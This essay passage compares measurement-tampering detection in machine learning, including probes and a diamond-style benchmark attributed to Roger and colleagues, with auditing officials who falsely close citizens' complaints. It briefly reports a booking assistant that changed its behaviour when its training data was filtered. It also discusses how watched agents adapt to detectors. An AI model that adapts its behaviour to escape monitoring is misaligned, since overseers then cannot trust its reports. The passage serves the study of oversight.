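
The probes depend on what the model has computed about each case. An auditor can train a model on a council's files, but it learns only what the files reveal. An official who never visited the street knows that he didn't, but his closing note may not show it. The comparison with machine learning is closer if an AI system handled the complaint, because an auditor with access to that system can examine what it had computed when it marked the case as resolved.

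Unlike sensors, which an observer can install and adjust, residents can refuse to answer, bargain or change their minds. Checking a diamond every minute wrongs no one, but a government that monitored residents' conversations for hidden dissatisfaction would give them a new grievance and a new reason to keep quiet. Developers may reasonably treat an unreliable measurement as a fault and replace it, but a resident whose answers disagree with the engineer's still has a right to complain. A detector should therefore examine what officials do, and a high suspicion score should never be a reason to close a complaint or visit the person who made it.

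The benchmark also depends on each case having a true answer independent of the measurements. Roger and colleagues think detection will help most with concrete outcomes that people can recognise soon afterwards, such as whether a power plant really generated electricity. Whether a blocked drain was cleared or an unpaid pension paid is an outcome of this kind. But whether a hearing was fair or an apology adequate depends partly on the judgement of the person who received it, so her answer partly decides whether there has been redress, as well as indicating it. If an official talks her into accepting a poor apology, there is no hidden fact like the missing diamond to detect. An observer can only ask how he obtained her agreement, and whether she would keep to it once she knew how he had done so.

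Officials will also adapt to the detector. Roger and colleagues used fixed cases, so nothing in their test was trying to escape detection, a limitation they acknowledge. The booking assistant changed its behaviour when the researchers filtered its training data, even though it could not see the filter's instructions. Officials can read the audit rules, hire lawyers and ask colleagues in other districts what triggers an inspection. Keeping the rules secret would slow them down, but an official who faces punishment is entitled to know the case against him. One compromise is to publish what counts as a false closure and keep secret which cases engineers will visit.

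Officials can expose tampering as well as adapt to detection. A petition officer, Mr Zhang, told Hu and colleagues that a completion rate isn't a resolution rate. An office that replaces its clerks with many copies of one AI system may lose people like him, and with them a source of evidence independent of its own figures.
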